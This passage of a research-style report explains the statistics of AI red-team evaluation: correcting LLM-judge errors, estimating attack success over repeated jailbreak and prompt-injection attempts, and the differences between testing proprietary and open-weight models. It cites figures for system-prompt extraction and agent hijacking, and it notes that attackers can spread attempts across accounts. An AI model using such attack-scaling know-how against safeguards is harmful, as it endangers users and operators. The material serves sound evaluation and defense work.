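where H_lab is the share of the labelled sample that people call harmful, F_lab is the share of the same sample that the judge flags, and F_rest is the share it flags among the remaining responses. The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. With λ = 0 the estimate is just the average of the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI.

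For example, suppose a test produces 4,000 responses and people label 400 of them at random. They find 32 harmful ones, or 8%. The judge flags 6% of the labelled responses but only 5% of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to have a slightly higher share of harmful responses than the whole set. PPI therefore lowers the estimate by the full one-point difference, to 7%.

PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When there are many more unlabelled responses than labelled ones, the best λ is close to the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of passed responses that are harmful. If 18 of the judge's 24 flags in the labelled sample were correct and it missed 14 harmful responses, that difference is 0.71. A small adjustment for sample size lowers λ to 0.64, and the estimate is about 7.4%. If the judge were useless, λ would be near zero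 and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the human labels.

This fallback gives PPI++ a large advantage with weak judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as any other standard estimator that uses the same data. Unless the judge is perfect, the original PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still. In the paper's simulations of 2,000 responses with 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

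Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They used two OpenAI models as judges and human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons, which gave 41 to 49 human votes for each pair of models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end covers nearly every possible win rate.

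PPI++ did better than Rogan–Gladen here, but it doesn't seem to have improved on using the human votes alone. For 41 to 49 votes, the usual formula gives intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts added little information.

### How large does the calibration set have to be?

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each true rate, their corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives canceled out. Two hundred labels are therefore enough to produce a reliable interval with a fairly good judge.

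These labels may not be enough to give a narrow interval. If the same simulated judge flagged half the responses, 100 harmful and 100 harmless labels would leave an interval about 21 points wide, even with unlimited test responses. Lee and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which the judge flags 30% of responses, and say that about 200 labels bring the width below 10 points. By their formula, that width requires about 200 labels of each kind, and 100 of each give about 13 points. The example is also unusually easy because the judge's false positive rate is 30% too, so the corrected estimate is zero and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero.

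The mix of labels also matters. At a low ASR nearly all the responses are harmless, so a small error in the false positive rate affects the result more than a similar error in sensitivity. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}$$

where m₀ is the number of harmless responses in the calibration set and m₁ the number of harmful ones. For a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% that flags 5% of responses, this recommends eight or nine harmless labels for each harmful one. The rule holds only for accurate judges, and the tester has to estimate the error rates from a small pilot sample first.

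Before building a calibration set, a tester should ask whether the same human labels would give a better estimate on their own. Lee and colleagues compared their corrected estimate with the plain average of the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, the human labels alone were more precise for all seven judges they tried, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to matching them. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate was more precise with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

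The judge must be more accurate when the success rate is low. If the true ASR is 5% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be about 96% to meet the condition that Lee and colleagues derive for large samples. With a less accurate judge, the developer would get a more precise estimate by having people label a random sample of responses. In large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as that human-labeled estimate, because it can set λ to zero.

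For a test as small as the worked example, the developer could skip the statistics and have people label all 400 responses, which would cost about $740 at the $1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid. Gao's calibration set has 596 labels, so measuring a judge that thoroughly would cost more than labeling the whole test. Corrections make more sense for a test that has tens of thousands of responses or that the developer repeats every week.

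### What breaks when the target model changes?

A developer who tests a new version every week will want to label one calibration set and reuse it. Whether this works depends on what has changed since people labelled it.

If only the share of harmful responses has changed since calibration, Rogan–Gladen still works and PPI does not. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half the responses in the calibration set are harmful. The judge's false positives and false negatives cancel in that set, so PPI makes no correction. In a new test where 5% of responses are harmful, the judge flags 14%. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 0.04/0.80, or 5%. PPI leaves it at 14%, and PPI++ with the λ that was best for the calibration set gives 21%.

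Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because it is more precise. The two recommendations are compatible because Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of the test itself, whereas Lee and colleagues allow them to come from somewhere else.

Reuse requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the new responses as on the old ones. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that testers usually keep the same judge and instructions. But the same judge can be much less accurate on a new target model, as Song and colleagues found, or on a new attack or category of harm. The assumption is therefore least safe in these tests, where developers would most like to rely on it.

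Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, worked out how much damage a changed error rate does. If a tester corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B, then with large samples the result is off by

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_A\,\Delta Se - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta Sp}{J_B}$$

where ΔSe and ΔSp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B. For example, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97% on B, and A's true ASR is 5%. If specificity is two points lower on A, the corrected ASR comes out at about 7%. Sensitivity would have to fall by about 40 points to move the estimate as far in the other direction. At low success rates, a slight rise in false alarms can therefore hide a serious loss of sensitivity.

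Comparing two models with one shared calibration set has a further drawback. When the tester subtracts one corrected score from the other, most of the formula cancels and leaves

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

As long as J is positive, a shared correction cannot change which model looks safer. It only widens the gap, so if the judge ranks the models in the wrong order, the corrected result will be wrong by more.

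Fiedler demonstrated this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test with a public answer key. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answers hidden, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy on biology, in percentage points. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points.

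| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. Separate calibration with Rogan–Gladen avoided this false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to identify a winner. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference.

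Biology was an extreme case because both judges could barely tell Gemma's good reasoning from its bad reasoning, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18. The mathematics results are more worrying in one respect, because the shared correction failed even though the judges were better and their J did not differ significantly between the two models. It gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero, when the models were really almost equal.

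These judgments were about correctness on exam questions, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to safety tests, but the algebra does. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each target model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. Measuring them requires human labels for every model, which brings back much of the labeling that a shared calibration set was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise is to label a small random sample from each new version, check whether the old error rates still fit, and build a new calibration set when they don't.

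### How much human labelling can a judge save?

Even with fresh labels and the best available estimator, there is a limit on what a judge can add. Dorner and colleagues showed that with yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of labels, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. More verdicts from the same judge can't raise this limit. If ρ² is 0.5, then 200 human labels and a million verdicts are worth at most 400 human labels.

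Dorner and colleagues then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it grades. Such a judge can at best halve the human labelling needed. The result is usually described as a problem for testing the newest models, which may be more capable than any available judge, but the framework also includes safety benchmarks, where a model's score is the share of its responses that are safe. A model with a true ASR of 5% therefore scores 95%, and a judge has to be right on more than 95% of its responses before it can do better than halve the labelling.

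This makes sense because a judge that passed everything would also be right 95% of the time and would be worthless. The safer the target model, the more accurate the judge must be to provide any information. For a model with an ASR of 1%, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

The formula gives these limits for particular judges:

| Judge | True ASR | 100 human labels are worth at most |
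|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gao's error rates | 25% | 112 |
| HarmBench classifier, Gao's error rates | 5% | 125 |
| Hypothetical judge, sensitivity 95%, specificity 99% | 5% | about 460 |

An excellent judge can therefore save a lot of labelling. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this exception and expect larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when plenty of data is available to train a specialised judge. Recognising a flat refusal is easy in this way, but judging the contested responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is not.

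The experiments agree with the theory. On MMLU, an older knowledge test, the limit stayed below two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Dividing the test into groups and correcting each one separately also helped a little, but it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels compared with human labelling divided the same way.

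Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limits apply to poorly instructed human graders. All these corrections assume the calibration labels are correct, so none would detect a mistake the labellers shared.

### A pass or fail with a known chance of error

A release decision may not need a precise estimate. The developer may only want to know whether the true ASR is below some limit, and how likely the test is to pass a model that exceeds it.

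Rough bounds on the judge's error rates can be enough to correct its results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, and extends this to judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output. In the worked example, if the developer knows only that sensitivity is between 80% and 95% and specificity is at least 96%, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts a flagged rate of 5% to a true rate between 1.1% and 6.3%, before allowing for sampling error.

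A pass-or-fail rule requires even less information about the judge. The developer doesn't need to know the specificity, because false alarms can only add flags and make a pass harder. Suppose the developer decided in advance to block the release if the true ASR is 10% or more, and has good evidence that the judge catches at least 80% of harmful responses. A model at the limit would then have at least 8% of its responses flagged on average, or 32 out of 400. A rule that passes a model at 20 flags or fewer would wrongly pass one at or above the limit less than 2% of the time, provided that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the claim is about.

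This reasoning depends on the judge catching 80% of harmful responses. If it catches only 40%, a model at the limit would produce as few as 16 flags on average, so 20 flags would be no evidence of safety. With Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity in Gao's data, the average could be as low as seven.

Showing that a judge's sensitivity is at least 80% requires harmful responses, and a fairly safe model produces few of them. At a true ASR of 5%, a random sample of 200 responses contains about ten. If the judge catches all ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 72%. The judge would have to catch 16 out of 16 to raise the lower end to 80%, and finding 16 harmful responses would take about 320 labels, nearly as many as there are responses in the test. The developer could collect harmful responses more easily by attacking a weaker model, but would then have to assume that the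 judge recognises harm equally well in the new model's responses.

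## What does a one-attempt score say about an attacker who keeps trying?

A one-attempt score is a poor guide to whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed, even if the judge never makes a mistake. It gives a minimum for the attacker's chance of success, because further attempts can't undo a success. But two models with the same score can differ greatly in how likely they are to fail at least once in a hundred attempts.

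### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a target model complies with a certain prompt with probability p each time it receives it, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it refuses N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. ASR@N, the share of harmful prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, is the average of this chance over all the prompts in a test.

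Two models that both score 1% on a single pass can have very different ASR@100. If the first has a 1% chance of complying with any prompt on each attempt, its ASR@100 is 63%. If the second always complies with 1% of the prompts and always refuses the others, its ASR@100 is still 1%. A third model that complies with every prompt 0.5% of the time would look twice as safe as either on a single pass, yet its ASR@100 is 39%. We therefore can't use one-attempt scores to rank models by how well they withstand a persistent attacker.

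The first two models are the extremes. If attempts are independent, ASR@N can't fall below ASR@1 or rise above 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N. It reaches the upper bound only when every prompt has the same chance of a successful attack on each attempt. In the worked example, where the judge flagged 5% of 400 responses, ASR@100 could be anywhere from 5% to 99%.

### Real models lie between the extremes

Some of the best public figures come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that a model reads while doing a task. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models. VentureBeat took its figures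 for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card, the developer's published account of a model's testing. The tests differ, so the table is not a ranking. The last column shows the maximum that the one-attempt rate allows.

| Target model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
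| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | 100% |

After 10 or 15 attempts, the rates are fairly close to the maximum. After 100 or 200 they are well below it, because the easy cases have already failed and the rest are much less likely to fail. Applying the formula to Opus 4.5's average of 4.7% gives 99%, but the actual rate was 63%.

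The growth also depends on the setting. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 was measured without additional safeguards, and the figure with them was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

Repeating attacks also had a large effect in earlier tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

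### Why the last prompts hold out

For a single prompt, the chance of holding out shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. For a whole set of prompts, the share that has held out usually shrinks much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference with data from repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. Each prompt followed the exponential formula, but for most target models the average over prompts followed a power law,

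$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants for a given model and attack. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of prompts that have never failed.

After N attempts, the prompts that have never failed are mostly those with a per-attempt failure probability below about 1/N. Making ten times as many attempts breaks most of those with a failure probability between 1/(10N) and 1/N. How fast the share of broken prompts grows therefore depends on how the failure probabilities are distributed close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of failure probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. A small b means many prompts are very hard to break.

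Llama 3 8B was the exception in their data. Every prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so no very resistant prompts slowed the growth of its ASR, which rose faster than a power law would predict.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the distribution of failure probabilities determines the growth, a tester can estimate the distribution from a modest number of attempts and calculate the growth from it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes depending on its two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used the same distribution to explain how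 models solve more coding and mathematics problems with more attempts.

Averaging (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution gives

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The approximation holds for large N and is again a power law, now with exponent α.

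The tester makes n attempts on each prompt, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Feng and colleagues' preferred estimator then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, suppose ASR@100 is 20% and α is 0.4. After 100 attempts, no attack has succeeded on 80% of prompts. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.40, which leaves 32%. The predicted ASR@1000 is therefore about 68%. If α could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.5, the prediction ranges from 60% to 75%. A larger α means faster growth, although one passage of the paper says the opposite.

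To test the method, Feng and colleagues combined three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench prompts, drew 100 of those attempts at random, and predicted ASR@1000 from the 100. The average prediction error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, but 1.25 according to the introduction. The 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, so the abstract is probably right.

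A simpler method, which applies 1 − (1 − p)^N to each prompt's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts is unbreakable, whereas SABER uses the results for the other prompts to estimate how many such prompts would eventually be broken. In one case the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, and SABER predicted 89.4% while the simpler method predicted 77.2%. SABER still underestimates more often than it overestimates, and underestimates are more dangerous for a release decision.

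The same experiments showed that the ranking of attacks can change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt than one called Text Augmentation. The fitted distributions imply an ASR@1 of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for Text Augmentation. By the 15th attempt Text Augmentation was ahead, and at 1,000 it had reached 92.6%, against 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Text Augmentation's α was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM. A developer who used one-attempt scores to decide which attack to defend against would have chosen ADV-LLM, although Text Augmentation is the greater threat from an attacker who keeps trying.

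### When the estimate goes wrong

The short formula is also inaccurate for the case with an ASR@100 of 20%. It relies on n being large compared with β. Feng and colleagues' fitted values of β never exceeded about 16, but an ASR@100 of 20% with an α of 0.4 implies a β of about 134. The exact formula gives an ASR@1000 of 57%, which the short formula overstates by 11 points. Feng and colleagues' correction for such cases adds β + (α − 1)/2 to each number of attempts, which brings the estimate back to 57%.

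This model would score only about 0.3% on a single pass, or roughly one flag in 400 prompts. Developers of fairly safe models would most want a forecast for a target like this, but SABER's accuracy on such targets is unknown because the true ASR@1000 was at least 72% in all 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues tested.

The Beta distribution is another assumption, and it passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. It also implies that every prompt fails eventually, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as attempts increase. If some prompts are unbreakable, for instance because a filter always blocks them, the ASR levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable prompts. But a tester would have trouble estimating that share, because 100 refusals in a row look the same whether a prompt's failure probability is zero or one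 in a million.

The budget for such a test can be small. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also forecasts success over many attempts from a limited budget, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts that haven't failed yet should get more attempts.

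### Forecasting rare failures among many queries

SABER describes an attacker who repeats a fixed set of requests. A developer may also want to know what happens when thousands of people each send a different query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study this case. If query i has failure probability p_i and each query gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is

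$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of getting at least one harmful response can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 independent queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues measure the failure probabilities of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest one among up to 90,000. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest:

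$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψ_n is the score that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b are the fitted constants. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Extending the line predicts the score of the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

In tests with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The misses were often large, since the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for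 the straight-line method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any response that contained a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

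The two methods depend on opposite ends of the distribution. After many attempts, SABER's forecast depends on the most resistant prompts, because the model has already failed on the others. Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on the most vulnerable queries. A method that fits well at one end may fit poorly at the other, so a tester should choose the method that matches the threat model. SABER also extrapolated over a much shorter distance, from 100 attempts to 1,000, which partly explains why its errors look much smaller.

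Both methods need estimates of very low probabilities, which take many samples to measure directly. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses, a tester who samples 500 has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead alters the target model's internal activity to make it less safe, samples from the altered model, and weights each response by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. 500 samples were then enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a tester with only query access can't use it.

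### False alarms add up too

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a target model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000. Within 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

In a test of 400 prompts, the harness would record about 250 successes even though the model never complied. A specificity of 99.9% is far better than the HarmBench classifier's 84% in Gao's data. With a specificity of 99%, the harness would record false successes on 63% of prompts after only 100 attempts at each.

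These figures assume that false alarms are independent, so they overstate the problem when a model repeats itself. A judge at temperature 0 will nearly always give the same verdict on the same refusal. False alarms accumulate faster when the responses vary, as they do when the attacker changes the prompt.

Harmful responses that the judge misses distort the result less over many attempts than in a single pass. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time and the judge catches only half of those responses, a single pass will, on average, report half the true attack success rate. After 100 attempts, there is a 92% chance that the judge has flagged at least one harmful response, close to the 99% chance that the model has produced one. Repeated attempts don't help if the judge always misses a certain kind of harm, but otherwise a tester who plans many attempts should worry more about the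 judge's specificity than its sensitivity.

False alarms also affect forecasts. Feng and colleagues counted a success whenever the judge recorded one, without human labels. If a judge has even a small chance of flagging any given response, every prompt will appear to fail eventually, and SABER will partly forecast the judge's errors. The close match between predicted and measured ASR@1000 doesn't rule this out, because both figures depend on the same judge.

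*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn and colleagues, highlights a comparison in which the repeated-sampling attack Best-of-N had the highest uncorrected attack success rate of any attack. When they multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, Best-of-N had the lowest.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the size of that drop. The detailed results in the main text are for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four target models. The correction can't add successes that the judge missed. Multiplying by precision also treats each successful prompt as if it had one flagged response. If a fifth of flags are correct, one flag gives a 20% chance that the model complied, but five independent flags give a 67% chance that it complied at least once. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

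Repeated sampling also produces genuine successes. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which people checked the responses by hand and still found that sampling many of them could break a model, sometimes with the prompt unchanged. A person has to read the flagged responses to find out how much of a given attack's success is real. One confirmed success per prompt is enough, so this takes less work than it sounds.

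### Why one-attempt and many-attempt results belong apart

Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers must report single-trial and many-trial results separately, partly because false successes accumulate over many trials. They want researchers to account for the judge's false positive rate when deciding whether a many-trial result is significant, and to check flagged responses by hand wherever possible.

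Their other reason is that attacks use different resources. An attack that makes thousands of cheap attempts may save money but attract attention, while one that concentrates its computation on a single prompt needs very few queries. An ASR of 60% for the first and 40% for the second doesn't show which is more dangerous, because that depends on what the attacker can afford and what the provider can detect. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate.

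A curve of ASR against the number of attempts would satisfy both recommendations, and a harness that already collects 100 responses per prompt can produce one without collecting more. Few developers publish even a few points of such a curve. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. It found no multi-attempt results from Google or Meta.

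### Blocked attackers and adaptive ones

ASR@N describes an attacker who makes exactly N independent attempts with a fixed method. Feng and colleagues' data fit that description because they sampled every attempt separately. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how well SABER would predict the results of a real campaign.

Real attempts may be less independent. A model under greedy decoding will mostly repeat its first answer, so a thousand identical requests may be little more likely to succeed than one. Within a conversation, an earlier refusal can influence the next answer.

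Providers can also interrupt the attempts. Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of their study partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. If a provider reliably stops an attacker after 20 attempts, ASR@20 is the relevant figure, and ASR@1000 exaggerates the risk. A developer who relies on suspensions should test how well the provider detects attacks, as well as testing the model, since an attacker with many accounts can spread the attempts among them.

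An attacker who reads each refusal and changes approach may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Suppose the probability of success is 0.1% for each of the first 100 attempts, then rises to 1% for each of the next 100 because of what the attacker has learned. The chance of at least one success in all 200 attempts is then 67%, compared with 18% if the probability had stayed at 0.1%. A forecast from the first 100 attempts would miss the increase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method, which assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

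A public competition that CAISI helped analyse provides some evidence about adaptive human attackers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, using 13 leading models as targets. They could revise their attacks as they went, and every model failed at least once. Such competitions are expensive and hard to repeat for each new version of a model, so a developer will probably use automated repetition for routine tests. The ASR@N from those tests may be too low for an attacker who adapts, even if the judge is perfect.

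## Do the same problems affect proprietary and open-weight models?

Most of the same problems affect both kinds of model, because judges misgrade responses from either kind and attackers retry against both. The main difference is how much an outside tester controls. A proprietary model runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can change it at any time, so a tester may be unable to repeat a test. An open-weight model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the files, but the tester has to choose settings that a provider would otherwise choose, and users can choose different ones.

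| Can an outside tester... | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| fix the version? | Only if the provider offers dated versions, and only until it retires them | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| see the system prompt and filters? | Often not | Yes, the tester supplies them |
| see token probabilities and internal activity? | Probabilities sometimes, internal activity no | Yes |
| set the temperature? | Depends on the provider | Yes |
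| repeat harmful prompts thousands of times? | Only at the risk of suspension | Yes, if they can pay for the computing |
| know which version people will use? | Mostly | No |

### What a tester can't control in a proprietary model

A name such as GPT-4o covers several versions of a model, and a provider can move the name to a new version without telling anyone. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested how much the version matters. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the response, so the test needed no judge.

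The success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4.6% for one version and 16.1% for the next, so the newer version was less safe. For GPT-4o it fell from 1.0% to 0.1% and then rose to 0.2%, while all three versions of GPT-4 Turbo were close to 2%. OpenAI had labelled these versions, so they weren't silent updates, but they show how much a score can depend on which version of a model is tested. An upgrade can also improve a model overall but make it worse in the area a tester cares about. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 120 models on safety, security and privacy, and found that GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor but 21.7 points lower on privacy.

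Updates matter just as much when the proprietary model is the judge. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hate-speech detection that had named its model only as GPT-4. Three versions then available from OpenAI caught 82%, 62% and 41% of the hateful posts. If a judge's sensitivity halved between two safety tests, the reported ASR could fall by nearly half even if the target model stayed the same. Error rates measured on a calibration set before the update would no longer apply.

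Providers also retire old versions, and after that nobody can repeat the test. If the tester saved the responses, an auditor can still check the verdicts but can't collect more responses to find out whether the saved ones were typical.

A proprietary product usually includes more than a model, and the provider may add filters and a system prompt that outsiders can't read. When a harmful prompt fails, the tester often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The distinction matters if the provider later changes the filter, or if another company builds a product on the same model without it.

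Researchers disagree about whether to leave filters on during evaluation. Deniz and colleagues left them on because that is how users encounter the models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, switched them off for two proprietary models so that cybersecurity questions would not cause requests to fail. Either choice can be right, but comparing a filtered proprietary model with an unfiltered open-weight one reveals little about the models themselves.

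With an open-weight model, a tester can also calculate how likely a particular response is instead of waiting for it to appear. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. The formula gives even a very low probability directly, without the thousands of responses that repeated sampling would take. Many providers withhold these probabilities or show only those of the few most likely tokens. They also don't expose the internal activity that Panfilov and colleagues used to detect faked answers.

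Tamba noted that some newer models no longer have a temperature setting. Testers of these models can't reduce noise with greedy decoding or check whether the model behaves worse when its choices are more random. They need several responses per prompt to get a stable score.

Collecting those responses increases the risk of a suspension, which is partly why Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of their study. A suspension halfway through leaves the remaining prompts unanswered. A tester who fears suspension may drop the most dangerous prompts or make fewer attempts, and the score will then reflect milder requests and less persistence than a real attack would involve. The tester can ask the provider for permission, but this gives the provider a say in who tests its model and how.

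### Open-weight models leave more settings to the tester

Someone who tests an open-weight model has to do work that a provider's servers would otherwise do, such as applying the chat template, a fixed format that uses special control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The tester also has to choose a numerical precision. Developers commonly publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, but many users quantise them (round them to fewer bits) so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

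Beyer and colleagues measured how much these choices can change a result. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on the first 100 HarmBench prompts and varied the setup slightly each time. They regard every setup in the table as one a researcher might use in good faith.

| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
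| Recommended by Meta | From nanoGCG, the official software | 16-bit | 78% |
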